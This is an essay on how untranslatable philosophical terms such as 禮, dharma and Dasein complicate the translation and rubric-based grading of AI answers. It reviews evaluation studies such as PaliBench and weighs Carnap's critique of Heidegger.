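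Both English versions can also wrongly suggest that the details of a ceremony never change. According to the chapter with the fish and turtles, offerings should depend on what people's land produces and how good the harvest was, and the time is the first consideration in 禮. So whatever cannot be altered must be more fundamental than the choice of offering.

The grammar leaves two more questions open. Hansen and Wong explain that the character 可 can mean either "can" or "may", so the sentence might mean that people are unable to change something or that they are forbidden to change it. The construction can also pick out part of a larger whole, in which case 禮 is the part of 理 that stays fixed, and other parts may vary. An English translator has to settle both questions, and a grader who sees only the translation won't know there was a choice.

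The surrounding text helps with the choice of noun. A parallel sentence describes music as feeling that cannot be changed in the *Record* and as harmony that cannot be changed in the *Xunzi*. Both texts then say that music brings people together while 禮 marks the differences between them. Those differences are between parent and child or ruler and minister, which favours "pattern" or "order". A criterion or reference answer that quotes the sentence alone omits this evidence.

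The similarity in sound may be deliberate. Rosemont notes that Chinese writers sometimes defined a word by another that sounded like it. Reconstructions of ancient pronunciation give the two words different vowels, so the resemblance was probably weaker then than in modern Mandarin. English translations lose the resemblance. Pinyin keeps the sound but doesn't convey the meaning, so writing the character beside it, as in "*li* (禮)", gives both to anyone who can look the character up.

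### Terms that depend on their neighbours

Rosemont and Ames doubted that a better English word would solve the problem. They held that a philosophical term gets its sense from a *concept cluster*, the group of related terms that people reason with when they use it. Rosemont's example is "truth", which goes with "sentence", "proposition", "fact" and "reference" in English-language philosophy. He thought the nearest idea in early Chinese texts belongs with authenticity, trustworthiness and integrity. Translating a Chinese word as "true" therefore encourages readers to ask which proposition is true, when the text may be about how to be a genuine person. Ames concludes that translators should go beyond word-for-word equivalents and help students understand the key Chinese terms for themselves.

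Hansen and Wong defend a similar view by appealing to inference. To understand "uncle", they say, is to be able to infer a sentence with "male" from one with "uncle". Two words paired in a dictionary may support different inferences when used with the other words in their languages. Their main example is 義, usually translated as "righteousness", which they prefer to call "morality". Translators tend to split 禮義 into two things, such as "propriety and righteousness", but Hansen and Wong read it as a single position, morality based on ritual. On their reading, the ancient schools were arguing about what morality is, whereas the usual translations make it look as if each school used "righteousness" in its own sense. Other scholars would defend the split, since Chinese often joins two nouns without a word for "and".

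One criterion in the mourning rubric was whether the answer considers the daughter's right to decide for herself. On the cluster view, "right" belongs with "autonomy", "consent" and "interference", while 禮 in the *Analects* belongs with respect for parents, *ren* (仁, humaneness) and the duties of particular roles. An answer can be well reasoned in the second group of terms without using any from the first. Adding a gloss to *li* wouldn't change that answer's mark on the criterion, because the criterion is worded in terms from the first group.

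Critics reply that this way of thinking exaggerates the differences between traditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* lists "excessively stark contrasts" among the most frequent faults in the field, along with treating the two sides as alike too readily. Some claims about what Chinese thought lacks have proved doubtful. Writers once held that it did not distinguish mind from body, but the sinologists Paul Goldin and Edward Slingerland have since argued that it did. The historian Michael Puett warns that generalizing about a whole culture hides what was distinctive about a particular claim when someone first made it. Ames replied to such critics that failing to generalize responsibly is even more dangerous, because students need to know about the unfamiliar assumptions behind Chinese philosophy.

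According to the answer about the daughter, practising the rites will shape what she feels, which gives the critics some support. Aristotle held that people become virtuous by performing virtuous actions, so a reader trained only in Greek philosophy can already follow part of the argument. Aristotle says almost nothing about ritual, as Hansen and Wong point out, and the reader would have to learn that part. But this is much easier than learning a foreign system of thought from nothing. Hansen and Wong see no barrier to full translation between the two languages once philosophical confusions are cleared up, so they are closer to Davidson than their talk of different conceptual schemes suggests.

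It is also hard to decide which neighbours count. The Mohists, rivals of the early Confucians, tied morality to benefit and criticized the Confucians for valuing tradition for its own sake. If every connection helps to fix what a word means, then Mohists and Confucians meant different things by 義 and were not really disagreeing, which is the same result that Hansen and Wong object to in the usual translations. If only some connections matter, defenders of the cluster view have to specify which ones, and an English reader may already share many of them. The view is more convincing as advice to read a term together with the few others that an argument relies on. A grader can follow that advice with a short glossary.

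### Whether automatic metrics notice a wrong sense

Graders who can't read Chinese depend on translations, and they may rely on software to check them. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues tested how well such software works in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (August 2026). Three specialists read various language models' translations of 150 difficult passages and noted the errors that would mislead a scholar. The team used these to define eight types of error. They then made one change to each of a set of translations by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and paired the original with the changed version. After two trained readers checked a sample, 1,031 pairs with an error and 334 with a harmless change remained.

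The team ran 13 versions of the standard metrics on these pairs. Some count overlapping words or letters, some are neural networks trained on human ratings, and the GEMBA metrics use a GPT model as a judge. Many of the 13 compare the translation with a reference translation, here Legge's.

The error closest to the problem of *li* is modern-sense substitution, the researchers' term for giving a classical word its modern meaning. In their example, a man "looking very serious" becomes a man "looking very colorful". The same could happen to 禮, which in modern Chinese often means a gift or good manners, and to 理, which can mean "reason" or "to pay attention to". Only one of the 13 metric versions reliably detected this type of error. It was a version of Google's neural metric MetricX-24 that uses the English reference but not the Chinese text, and its response was only about a fifth as strong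 as its response to a wrong pronoun. None of the four GEMBA versions reliably detected the error, although all four detected cruder mistakes, such as a crow turning into a pigeon. No metric reliably detected a wrong tense or a wrong title, such as "king" for "duke".

These numbers need some care because Quinjica and colleagues standardized each metric's score changes before comparing them, which normally subtracts the average. A negative value may then mean only that the score changed less than average, though the researchers sometimes take it to mean that the metric scored the faulty translation higher than the correct one. The comparison between types of error is safer, and it shows that giving a word its modern sense is clearly harder to detect than a wrong pronoun.

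Nearly all the metrics accepted the harmless changes, one of which added Chinese characters in brackets after a person's name. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to write "*li* (禮)", though the study tested this only on names. It did not test replacing "propriety" with "ritual", so we don't know whether a metric that relies on Legge would penalize a sound translation that uses another word. Only 6.4% of the data came from texts written after 220 CE, so the results provide little evidence about the later period, when 理 became the leading concept of Confucian metaphysics. The study also covers translations rather than philosophical arguments, so a metric that caught every error in it could still be useless for judging whether an answer about 禮 is well reasoned.

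### Keeping the character and adding commentary

When Vietnamese can't fully capture a Chinese term, the system in *Graphilosophy* (Do, Le-Tran and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Chinese character, links it to several Vietnamese approximations and attaches a scholar's explanation. The system, released in March 2026, covers the Four Books, the core Confucian texts, in both languages. It stores 2,222 sentences, a dictionary and 80 pieces of commentary as a network of linked entries.

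Vietnamese has this problem too. It borrowed the word *lễ* from 禮, but Do and colleagues say *lễ* stresses ceremony, while the classical term also covers broader social norms. The Vietnamese word for 仁 has picked up Buddhist associations that Confucius's term lacked. A Vietnamese rubric that used *lễ* could therefore misrepresent 禮.

The researchers report one result that resembles the *li* problem. The characters 仁 (humaneness) and 人 (person) share the Vietnamese reading *nhơn*, and the system correctly distinguished them in 2,178 of 2,222 sentences, or 98%. The figure is hard to interpret because the total includes every sentence in the collection, even the many that contain neither character. The two characters also look different, so a program with access to the Chinese text could separate them by lookup. This suggests that giving the grader the characters would be an easy remedy for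 *li*.

The system had more trouble with 樂, which means "music" or "joy" depending on its pronunciation. It sometimes confused the two in short sentences, such as the one in which Confucius ranks delighting in something above knowing it. Keeping the character doesn't help there, so the reader needs the context or the commentary. All the commentary comes from one Vietnamese scholar, Ly Minh Tuan, and the researchers acknowledge that this favours his tradition over Korean and Japanese ones. They designed the system so that others can add commentators.

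Six graduate students each tried the system for about 45 minutes. One task was to compare what different speakers in the texts say about 禮. Four students were positive about how much the system helped them learn, and some found the screen overwhelming when it showed many links at once. The researchers asked for the students' opinions but did not grade their conclusions about 禮, so this study doesn't test philosophical argument either.

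## Dharma, a word with several correct translations

Sanskrit *dharma* is spelled the same in all its senses, so a grader cannot tell them apart by spelling, as they can tell 禮 from 理 by the character in a Chinese text. The same is true of *dhamma*, its form in Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. "Duty", "law", "teaching" and "phenomenon" are each correct translations in some passages, and expert translators sometimes choose different ones for the same sentence. A grader who compares an answer with a single English translation can mistake a correct choice for an error.

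### The main senses

Dictionaries trace *dharma* to a root that means "to hold" or "to support". In Hindu law books it covers both the law a king should enforce and the duties that come with a person's class and stage of life. In Buddhist texts it most often means the Buddha's teaching, or the truth he taught. The plural can refer to the physical and mental events that make up experience, which translators call "phenomena" or "things". The word can also mean a quality, as in the Buddha's last words, which describe conditioned things as *vayadhammā*, "subject to decay".

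The context usually rules out most of these senses. The Buddhist formula *sabbe dhammā anattā* means that all phenomena are without a self, because "all teachings are without a self" would be a strange claim. The word is more ambiguous in a discourse where a disciple quotes the Buddha as saying that whoever sees dependent origination (the Buddhist account of how suffering arises from causes) sees the *dhamma*. If *dhamma* here means "the teaching", this person has grasped the central doctrine of Buddhism. If it means "the law of things", the person has seen how the world works, perhaps without ever hearing the teaching. The speaker may well mean both, but an English translator has to choose one or keep the Pali word. By the working definition, *dhamma* is untranslatable in this sentence but not in the formula about the self.

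In the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture, the translation of *dharma* affects what someone ought to do. The warrior Arjuna sees relatives and teachers in the opposing army and does not want to fight. Krishna, his charioteer and a god in human form, tells him that it is better to do one's own *dharma* badly than someone else's well. If *dharma* is translated as "duty", the line gives Arjuna a reason to fight, because fighting is a warrior's duty and renunciation is the duty of other people. The word also commonly means "religion" today, but in that sense the line warns against conversion and gives him no reason to fight. If a model cited the verse in an answer about professional obligations, a judge whose reference answer translates *dharma* as "religion" would probably mark the citation as irrelevant.

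Two readers could accept the same English sentence, with dharma translated as "duty", and still disagree about what it means. Chandra and Kulkarni (2022), in *Semantic and sentiment analysis of selected Bhagavad Gita translations*, recount that Mahatma Gandhi read the war in the Gita as an image of the conflict in every human heart. Other leaders of the independence movement, such as Bal Gangadhar Tilak, argued that Indians had a sacred duty to fight British rule, just as Arjuna had a duty to fight.

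Chandra and Kulkarni compared three English versions of the *Gita*, one of which is based on Gandhi's Gujarati translation. They used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They found that the style and vocabulary varied widely but the message was mostly similar. However, they had removed the commentaries, where a translator can explain how to interpret a verse, so this similarity is only weak evidence that the translators would have agreed on what Krishna's advice requires.

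### How PaliBench scores a translation

In *PaliBench* (May 2026), Metzger and Phophichit tried to avoid relying on any single translation. They argue that a comparison with one reference is biased towards the scholarly tradition that produced it. Their test uses discourses from the Pali scriptures that three Buddhist monks have each translated into English. Bhikkhu Sujato writes modern, accessible English, Bhikkhu Thanissaro tends towards traditional terms, and Bhikkhu Bodhi is more academic.

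The monks had divided the discourses differently, so a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, first matched their English to short numbered segments of the Pali. A program then checked that the matched English occurred in the published translations, and the researchers discarded the 0.2% of segments that failed. They also removed passages that were incomplete, very short or nearly identical to others, and those whose translations differed greatly in length. This left 1,700 of the 4,003 passages. Ten language models then translated each passage without seeing the rest of the discourse or any sample translations.

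The main scores come from the following steps:

1. An embedding model converts the machine translation and the three human translations into embeddings.
2. A program calculates how similar the machine translation is to each human one, with 1 as the maximum. The highest of the three similarities is the headline score.
3. The program averages the three human embeddings and measures how far the machine translation is from this average. The distance is 1 minus the similarity.
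4. It divides that distance by the human translators' own mean distance from the average. The result is the *normalised drift*, and a translation that scores above 2.0 counts as an outlier.

The three translators' mean distance from their average was 0.043. A machine translation at a distance of 0.10 therefore has a normalised drift of 0.10 / 0.043, or 2.3, and counts as an outlier. One at a distance of 0.06 has a drift of 1.4 and does not count as an outlier.

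Gemini 3 Pro had the best headline score, at 0.946, and the fewest outliers, at 3.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.940 with 5.5% outliers, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.933 with 7.5%. The weakest model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, scored 0.888 with 40.3% outliers. Several other metrics, including counts of overlapping words, ranked the models similarly.

The best scores are higher than the average similarity between the monks' own translations, which is 0.891 for Thanissaro and Bodhi, 0.876 for Sujato and Bodhi, and 0.859 for Sujato and Thanissaro. This doesn't show that Gemini translates Pali better than the monks do. The headline score is raised by counting only the best of three comparisons, and the models may have seen all three translations in training, since they are free to read online. Metzger and Phophichit suggest such exposure as one reason why Claude Opus 4.5's translations often resemble Sujato's.

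The same figures also show that a single reference is risky, because a translation's score depends on which reference is used. Sujato's version would score 0.876 against Bodhi's alone and 0.859 against Thanissaro's alone.

### Where a fourth translator would land

Using three translators reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Each translator's version makes up a third of the average, which pulls the average towards that version. A fourth translator, whose version isn't included, is still at a disadvantage.

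We can estimate the size of the effect from the published similarities. The average similarity between two of the monks is 0.875. If every embedding has length 1, the average of the three has length √((1 + 2 × 0.875) / 3), or 0.957. This is also the monks' typical similarity to the average, which puts them at a distance of 0.043, the figure that Metzger and Phophichit report. A fourth translator whose similarity to each of the three is also 0.875 would have a similarity to their average of 0.875 / 0.957, or 0.914. The distance would be 0.086, and the normalised drift would be 2.0.

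So an expert who differs from the three monks as much as they differ from one another would, on average, land on the threshold for outliers, and the test might flag close to half of that expert's passages. This is an estimate from averages, and a real fourth translator could be closer to the others. Metzger and Phophichit mention other respected translators, such as Maurice Walshe, but left them out because too little of their work overlapped with the three monks'.

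The outlier rate therefore measures how closely a model follows these three translators, which only partly reflects accuracy. A rate of 3.4% is far lower than an equally independent human would probably get. A translator who offered a new and defensible reading of *dhamma* throughout a discourse could look less reliable than a model that repeated familiar ones.

### Do language models flatten the differences?

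Metzger and Phophichit also recorded which monk's translation each machine translation most resembled. For eight of the ten models, 63 to 74% of passages were closest to the version by Bodhi, who is also the translator nearest the average. They infer that models tend to converge on a conventional English that resembles a consensus, and warn of *interpretive flattening*, the loss of legitimate differences between interpretations. People who use AI to read discourses that nobody has translated may get only one interpretation where human scholars would have given them several.

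The warning is plausible, but the figures for Bodhi are weak evidence for it. Any text close to the average will often be closest to Bodhi's translation, because his is close to the average too. The researchers consider this explanation but think it is probably incomplete. To rule it out, they would need to know how often Bodhi's translation of a passage is the closest to the average. If that were also around 70% of the time, the models would show no special preference for his work. *PaliBench* gives only overall similarities to the average, which are 0.963 for Bodhi, 0.957 for Thanissaro and 0.952 for Sujato.

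The choice of metric is a bigger problem. Metzger and Phophichit use embeddings partly because "monks" and "mendicants" get nearly identical ones, so a translator isn't penalized for preferring one word. But their main example of what flattening would destroy is Sujato's use of "mendicant" for *bhikkhu*, which they call an argument about how to make the Pali term understandable without, for example, bringing in associations from other religions. Embeddings that barely distinguish the two words can't show whether the models have erased the difference. Sujato's distance from the others could come largely from his plainer style.

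Sujato was the closest translator for 48.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's passages and 42.1% of Gemini 3 Pro's, higher shares than for any other model. The researchers take this as a sign that convergence isn't inevitable, and it does show that not every model favours Bodhi. But if everyone read translations that resembled Sujato's, they would still be reading one voice. And because the models translated each passage separately, a model that sounds like Sujato in some places and Bodhi in others might change its word for *dhamma* halfway through a discourse, losing the consistency that makes either man's reading useful.

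A better test would compare the models with each other. If the ten models' translations are much more alike than the monks' are, the models have converged, whichever monk they resemble. Anyone could run this comparison, because Metzger and Phophichit have published the models' translations. Another test would skip embeddings and count how each model translates a few disputed terms, such as *dukkha*, which can be "suffering", "stress" or "unsatisfactoriness". It would be direct evidence of flattening if nearly all the models used "suffering" in passages where the monks disagree. Until someone runs such a test, the best support for the warning is that the leading models' translations are much closer to the average than a fourth human's probably would be.

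### Checking the flagged translations

A translation with a high drift score is unusual, but not necessarily wrong. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) examined the difference in June, in *From Outliers to Errors*. They had four newer models translate the same 1,700 passages and selected every translation with a normalised drift above 1.5. They calculated distance differently this time, and 1.5 on the new scale is roughly 2.25 on the old one. Three other models, given the Pali and all three human versions, then judged the 1,203 selected translations.

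The panel accepted 865 of the translations (72%) as valid. It labelled 169 as minor errors, which a careful translator would correct but which leave the main meaning intact, and 169 as major errors, which would mislead a reader. The last column of the table excludes Grok 4.3, the weakest of the four models, and is calculated from the researchers' figures for each model.

| Normalised drift | Translations | Valid | Minor error | Major error | Major error without Grok 4.3 |
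|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 726 | 79.9% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| 2.0 to 3.0 | 353 | 68.6% | 17.8% | 13.6% | 9.0% |
| Above 3.0 | 124 | 34.7% | 13.7% | 51.6% | 7.1% |

Metzger and colleagues conclude that drift predicts how serious an error is, since major errors become much more common as drift increases. But nearly all of the increase comes from Grok, which often left out part of a passage. For the other three models, the rate of major errors hardly changes, although only 42 of their translations scored above 3.0. High drift seems to be a good sign of missing text, but much less informative about a capable model that has translated the whole passage.

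Two of their examples show how badly drift can rank individual cases. In one verse, a monk explains that he begs for alms now, without first enjoying life's pleasures, because he doesn't know when his time will come. A compact translation scored 4.67 for drift, though both the panel and the researcher who checked it found nothing wrong. In another verse, the daughters of Māra, the tempter in Buddhist stories, promise to tie up the Buddha and bring him under their father's power. One model's translation had them promise to tie up their father instead, yet it scored only 2.48.

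The meaning of a third verse depends on the sense of *dhamma*. The speaker says that when he is angry he doesn't use harsh words, and adds *na ca dhammāni kittaye*. All three monks take *dhammāni* to mean his good qualities, so in Bodhi's version he says "I don't praise my virtues." GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro translated it the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote "nor do I praise unworthy things", and Grok wrote something similar. They may have misread the word as its opposite, *adhammāni*, which would look almost the same after *ca*. This turned a line about modesty into one about refusing to praise wrongdoing, and the panel labelled both translations as major errors. An ethicist who cited the verse would reach a different conclusion from each version. Mistakes with doctrinal terms made up 35 of the 169 major errors and 50 of the 169 minor ones.

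One of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, also labelled 300 translations by hand. The panel agreed with him on 80% of them but missed about half of the errors he found, most of them minor. The true share of valid translations among the 1,203 is therefore probably below 72%. He also found 14 minor errors and one major error among 100 translations with a drift score below 1.0, so a low score did not guarantee an error-free translation.

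He and the panel could see each translation's drift score as they worked. The models were instructed not to assume that a selected translation was wrong, but a high score may still have influenced the verdicts. Hiding the score would have made the link between drift and error more convincing.

### Judging without a reference, or with only one

In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (September 2026), Metzger looked for ways to find errors in LLM translations of texts that no human has translated. Three models each translated 15,493 Pali passages. Metzger then tested several warning signs, such as rare wording in the Pali or disagreement among the three models. Translating the English back into Pali and comparing it with the original also helped a little.

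The most useful method was to show three strong models only the Pali and the English and ask each to score the translation from 0 to 100. Metzger tested this on a sample of 3,000 translations that a panel had already checked for errors with the help of Sujato's version. The 10% with the worst scores included 81.6% of the major errors the panel had found. However, the panel consisted of the same three models, so part of this success may come from the models agreeing with their own earlier judgments.

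Metzger therefore labelled 500 translations himself. The judges scored a randomly chosen translation with a major error worse than another randomly chosen translation 97% of the time by the panel's labels and 92% of the time by his. Weaker judges, comparable to the models that had produced the translations, did so only 79% of the time by his labels.

Another of his results is better than it looks. The worst-scoring 10% of his own sample contained 47% of the major errors, compared with 82% in the larger sample. Even a perfect judge could have caught at most 55% in his sample, because it had 91 major errors and 10% of it is 50 translations.

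These judges had no English reference translation to compare against, which should make it easier for an unusual but correct translation to pass. They may still be biased toward the conventions of the published translations in their training data, and Metzger did not test whether they mark down a defensible minority reading.

The panel that checked for errors had only one reference and was much stricter than Metzger. It rejected 33% of the 310 translations he considered valid, labelling 96 as minor errors and six as major. In the June audit, where the panel saw all three human versions, it rejected only 14 of the 227 translations that the human checker had accepted, or 6%.

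The use of a single reference could explain this difference, since a panel given only Sujato's wording may mark Bodhi's as an error. But the two panels also consisted of different models, and Metzger deliberately filled his sample with difficult cases. He included a hundred of them because the panel had called them errors while the judges' scores put them outside the riskiest fifth. Measuring the effect of the single reference would require the same panel to label the same translations twice, once with Sujato's version alone and once with all three.

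## Dasein, an ordinary German word made technical

Translators of *dharma* choose among senses the word already had, but *Dasein* is difficult because Heidegger gave a familiar German word a new use. German readers have to learn that use, while English readers see either a foreign word or an English one that Heidegger did not choose.

### From "existence" to the one who asks

*Dasein* joins *da* ("there") to *sein* ("to be"). Earlier German philosophers used it for the existence of almost anything. Kant, for example, wrote about proofs of the *Dasein* of God. In everyday German it more often means the existence of people, according to John Macquarrie and Edward Robinson, who published the first English translation of Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) in 1962. They say Heidegger follows the everyday use, but often means the person who exists as well as the person's existence.

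He asks in the book what "being" means. Anyone who asks "What is being?" already understands the "is" in the question, at least vaguely, so he proposes to start by examining the entity that can ask. He calls this entity *Dasein*, and each of us is one. Dasein is distinguished by the fact that its own being is an issue for it. Unlike a table, which simply has its properties, a person has to be someone, and may choose a way of life, neglect the choice or grow into one without noticing. He therefore says that the essence of Dasein lies in its existence, meaning that what look like a person's properties are possible ways for that person to be.

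Heidegger avoids the word "man" because two old definitions come with it, the Greek one of an animal that has reason and the biblical one of a creature made in God's image. He also avoids "subject", "consciousness" and "person" because he thinks philosophers use them without asking what kind of being they are talking about.

Heidegger does not use *Dasein* strictly. In one passage he says that Dasein is man himself. In another he lists *Dasein* beside reality and validity as one of the places where being is found, probably in the older, general sense. His contemporary Karl Jaspers used the same word for a mere, superficial existence, which he contrasted with authentic *Existenz*. A grader who sees *Dasein* in an answer therefore needs to know whose sense of the word the answer is using.

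### What English translators have done

Macquarrie and Robinson called it an exaggeration to say that *Being and Time* can't be translated, but they left *Dasein* in German because the word was so important and English readers already knew it. Keeping the German avoids the unwanted associations of "man", but it makes an everyday word look like jargon. P. Christopher Smith, in his review *Being and Time. A Translation of "Sein und Zeit"*, complained that their version as a whole had turned "visceral prose into wooden terminology". The Heidegger scholar Thomas Sheehan is harsher in *Rewriting Heidegger*, calling the resulting English a "proprietary Pidgin" that only initiates understand.

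Joan Stambaugh's 1996 translation hyphenates the word as "Da-sein", which shows both parts and makes readers less likely to take it as plain "existence". But Heidegger himself hyphenated it in a few passages to draw attention to those parts, and readers of her translation can't tell which ones. Gorner (2012), in *A note on the translations*, finds Stambaugh's version more readable than the older translation but still quotes mostly from the older one, with his own improvements.

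Cyril Welch translates *Dasein* as "being-there" instead of leaving it in German. The French *être-là* is built the same way. His version came out in 2026, decades after he began translating passages for his students, as New Books Network's *Being and Time* (2026) recounts. Progressive Geographies' *Heidegger, Space and the New Translation of Being and Time* (2026) raises the objection that the German word also means existence, not simply a position in space. English readers will naturally take "there" to mean a location.

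Sheehan has used "ex-sistence" in his own work, from the Latin for "standing out". The word restores the link with existence and suggests someone who is open to the world. But Heidegger also uses a separate word, *Existenz*, which translators render as "existence". His formula would then read "the essence of ex-sistence lies in its existence", which is as circular when spoken as "*li* is the *li* that cannot be altered".

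"Human being" is the most readable translation of *Dasein* and refers to the right individuals. It would work in a sentence about Dasein picking up a hammer. It fails where Heidegger explains why he won't call us "man", because he would seem to be refusing to call human beings human. By the working definition, *Dasein* is untranslatable in that passage.

### Two answers under one criterion

Suppose someone asks a model why Heidegger thinks that psychology can't tell us what we are. The rubric includes the criterion "defines its key terms in plain English" (+3). One answer reads:

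Each of us has to decide how to live, unlike an object with fixed properties. Psychology misses this because it studies human beings as if they were such objects.

Another reads:

Heidegger calls each of us *Dasein*. In everyday German the word means existence, especially a person's. He uses it for anyone who has to live with the question of how to be, and who answers it even by ignoring it. He avoids "human being" because people who hear that phrase already think of an animal that can reason. Psychologists start from a picture like this, and the facts they collect, however good, can't show whether it is right.

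A judge who marks criteria as met or not met will probably give the first answer its 3 points, because an English reader wouldn't need to look up any of its words. A lenient judge will also give the second answer the points, accepting its paragraph as a definition. A strict one will object that the key term is still German, especially if the reference answer uses "human being" throughout. The second answer can therefore at best tie with the first on this criterion.

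The second answer is still the better account of Heidegger. The first is open to the objection that psychologists study people's decisions all the time. That objection doesn't affect the second answer, which presents Heidegger as criticizing the picture that research starts from. He says explicitly that he is not judging the positive work of psychologists, anthropologists or biologists. He objects that they inherit an idea of what a person is, and that no amount of data collected under that idea will call it into question.

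The criterion is still useful. A third answer might say only that Dasein is the entity for which Being is an issue and that psychology is "merely ontical", Heidegger's term for inquiry into facts about entities. Every phrase comes from the book, but a reader couldn't tell whether the writer understood any of them. Language models can produce any amount of such prose, and whoever wrote the criterion may have had that in mind.

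### Carnap's case for demanding a paraphrase

Rudolf Carnap, who thought Heidegger's sentences were of this empty kind, gave the best defence of the criterion. In *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language* (1932), he argued that a word has a meaning only if something settles which sentences containing it follow from which others. "Arthropod" meets this condition because "this is an arthropod" implies that the thing is an animal with a segmented body and jointed legs. Carnap then imagined someone who claims that some things are "teavy" and others are not, but that no sign distinguishes them. He concluded that "teavy" means nothing, whatever images the speaker connects with it.

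Meaningful words can also combine into a sentence without meaning, as in "Caesar is a prime number". Carnap's main example comes from Heidegger's 1929 lecture *What Is Metaphysics?*, and he explains it by comparing "Rain is outside" with "Nothing is outside". The two have the same grammar, so if we can go on to ask "What about this rain?", it seems that we can also ask "What about this Nothing?" But the second sentence means that there is no thing that is outside, which a logician writes as

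¬∃x Outside(x)

In logical notation, "rain" would remain a name, but "nothing" becomes a sign for "not" and a sign for "there is", which leaves no name to ask about. Heidegger still asks "What about this Nothing?" and answers that "The Nothing itself nothings". Carnap objects that "nothing" is not a name and that "to nothing" is an invented verb that never had a meaning.

Carnap considered whether he had misread Heidegger, who might be using "Nothing" for something people feel in anxiety. He rejected this reading because Heidegger opens the passage by saying that we should investigate being and "nothing else", where the word has its usual sense, and then asks about "this Nothing". Carnap also pointed out that Heidegger admits the conflict with logic and concludes that logic has to give way.

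Carnap's complaint about the verb "to be" comes closer to *Dasein*. "I am" looks like "I run", as if existing were something a person does. In modern logic we can say only that something of a certain kind exists, so "I am a European" implies "a European exists" but not "I exist". Carnap used this against Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Heidegger also thought Descartes had passed over the "I am" too quickly, but unlike Carnap, he concluded that there was something in it for philosophers to investigate.

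If Carnap is right, a judge who can't find a paraphrase has a good reason to withhold marks. But Carnap tests a sentence by asking what follows from it, not whether its words are plain. "Nothing is outside" is in plain English, and he blames sentences like it for leading philosophers astray. The answer that keeps *Dasein* does well on this test because it explains what calling someone Dasein implies and which implications of "human being" Heidegger wants to avoid.

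Carnap would have rejected both answers. He required every meaningful word to connect, through a chain of definitions, to sentences that report observations, and he accepted that this rules out all value judgments along with metaphysics. Nobody grading moral philosophy can adopt that requirement, because an answer about what the daughter ought to do would be meaningless whatever it said. A rubric writer can drop the demand for observations and still require an answer to say what follows from its claims, but this standard is much weaker than Carnap's argument and no longer counts against Heidegger in general.

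### Replies to Carnap

One reply, *The Elimination of Carnap's Critical Arguments Against Metaphysics Through Formal Semantic Analysis* by Petr Kusliy and a co-author, draws on linguistics. In languages such as Russian, a speaker who says that nothing is outside must also negate the verb, roughly "outside nothing isn't". If the verb expresses the negation, the word for "nothing" need not have the logical role Carnap gave it. They also argue that such words have other uses, and that doubt about what "the Nothing" refers to does not make a sentence ungrammatical. This undermines Carnap's claim that the sentence breaks a rule of logical grammar, but it doesn't explain what the sentence means.

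The sentence also has more than one English translation. Heidegger wrote *Das Nichts selbst nichtet*. Carnap's translator uses "nothings" for the verb, while *Does the Nothing Noth?* (1999) uses "noths". The German verb is odd, but it resembles *vernichten*, "to annihilate", so a German reader has some idea of what it might mean. "Nothings" lacks that hint and sounds more like a mistake.

Heidegger had given his own reply in *Being and Time*, before Carnap wrote. He apologizes for his awkward style and says that we lack most of the words, and above all the grammar, for describing being as opposed to telling stories about entities. He adds that Greek readers had to put up with the same thing when Plato and Aristotle wrote sentences unlike any in the historian Thucydides. The comparison is historically fair, but an author could use it to excuse any sentence. It helps only if the new wording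 eventually lets readers draw conclusions they couldn't draw before.

Historians have also questioned Carnap's fairness. Kienzler, in *Carnap's Conception of Philosophy*, calls the critique of Heidegger one of the few places where Carnap didn't try to give an opponent a fair chance. Gottfried Gabriel, in *Carnap's "Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language"*, treats it as a model case of the split between analytic and Continental philosophy, but traces Carnap's and Heidegger's positions to the same starting point in earlier German debates. Neither observation shows that Carnap's argument is wrong.

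Whether a demand for clarity is neutral between such traditions remains unsettled. Heidegger accepts some version of the demand, which suggests that it is neutral. Macquarrie and Robinson say that he seldom introduces a new use of a word without explaining it, though sometimes only after he has used the word many times. But he also thinks that the plain words for what we are already contain an answer to his question, so a rubric that insists on those words rules out his view before he has argued for it. Philosophers trained in the two traditions might agree that the third answer about psychology is empty and still disagree about whether the second is clear.

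### Technical words in Galen's Greek

Experiments on technical vocabulary mostly concern translation. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models from 2025 translate twenty paragraphs by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. Ten came from *On Mixtures*, an expository work with two published English translations, and ten from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English.

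Specialists read all 60 translations without knowing which model had produced them, and agreed on every error. They gave 1 penalty point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. They divided the total penalty by the number of words in the passage, multiplied by 100 and subtracted the result from 100. One critical error in a 200-word passage lowers the score by 12.5 points. The expository text averaged 95.2 and the recipe book 79.9.

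Two recipe passages full of obscure ingredients account for most of that gap, and without them the recipe book averages 91.4. Zainaldin and colleagues counted a word as rare if it occurred fewer than 50 times in a ten-million-word collection of Greek texts. Across the ten recipe passages, the share of rare words correlated with quality at −.97, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Without the two extreme passages, the correlation weakens to −.71, based on only eight passages. This is good evidence that crowding a passage with rare words puts quality at risk, but weaker evidence that each additional rare word lowers it.

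Little of this applies to *Dasein*. Galen's rare words name minerals, plants and the properties of drugs, and the models failed because they didn't know what the words referred to. They had no trouble with his more familiar technical terms, such as *dunamis* ("capacity") and *krasis* ("mixture"). *Dasein* is common in German, and philosophers have discussed Heidegger's use of it in English for decades. A frequency count wouldn't predict errors in translating it, because the count can't separate the everyday word from the technical one.

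*Energeia* is a closer parallel. In Galen it can mean "activity" or, more technically, "function", and the specialists recognized that such terms can be read in more than one way. But they were grading translations, so the study would not have covered an answer that chose "activity" and then argued badly from it.

Their treatment of words left in Greek is more useful for grading. They counted it as a failure when a model only spelled a term in English letters and left the reader uninformed or misled, but suggested that future models could transliterate uncertain terms if they added a best guess in brackets. A grader could treat *Dasein* similarly, giving no credit for the German word alone and full credit for the word with an explanation a newcomer can use.

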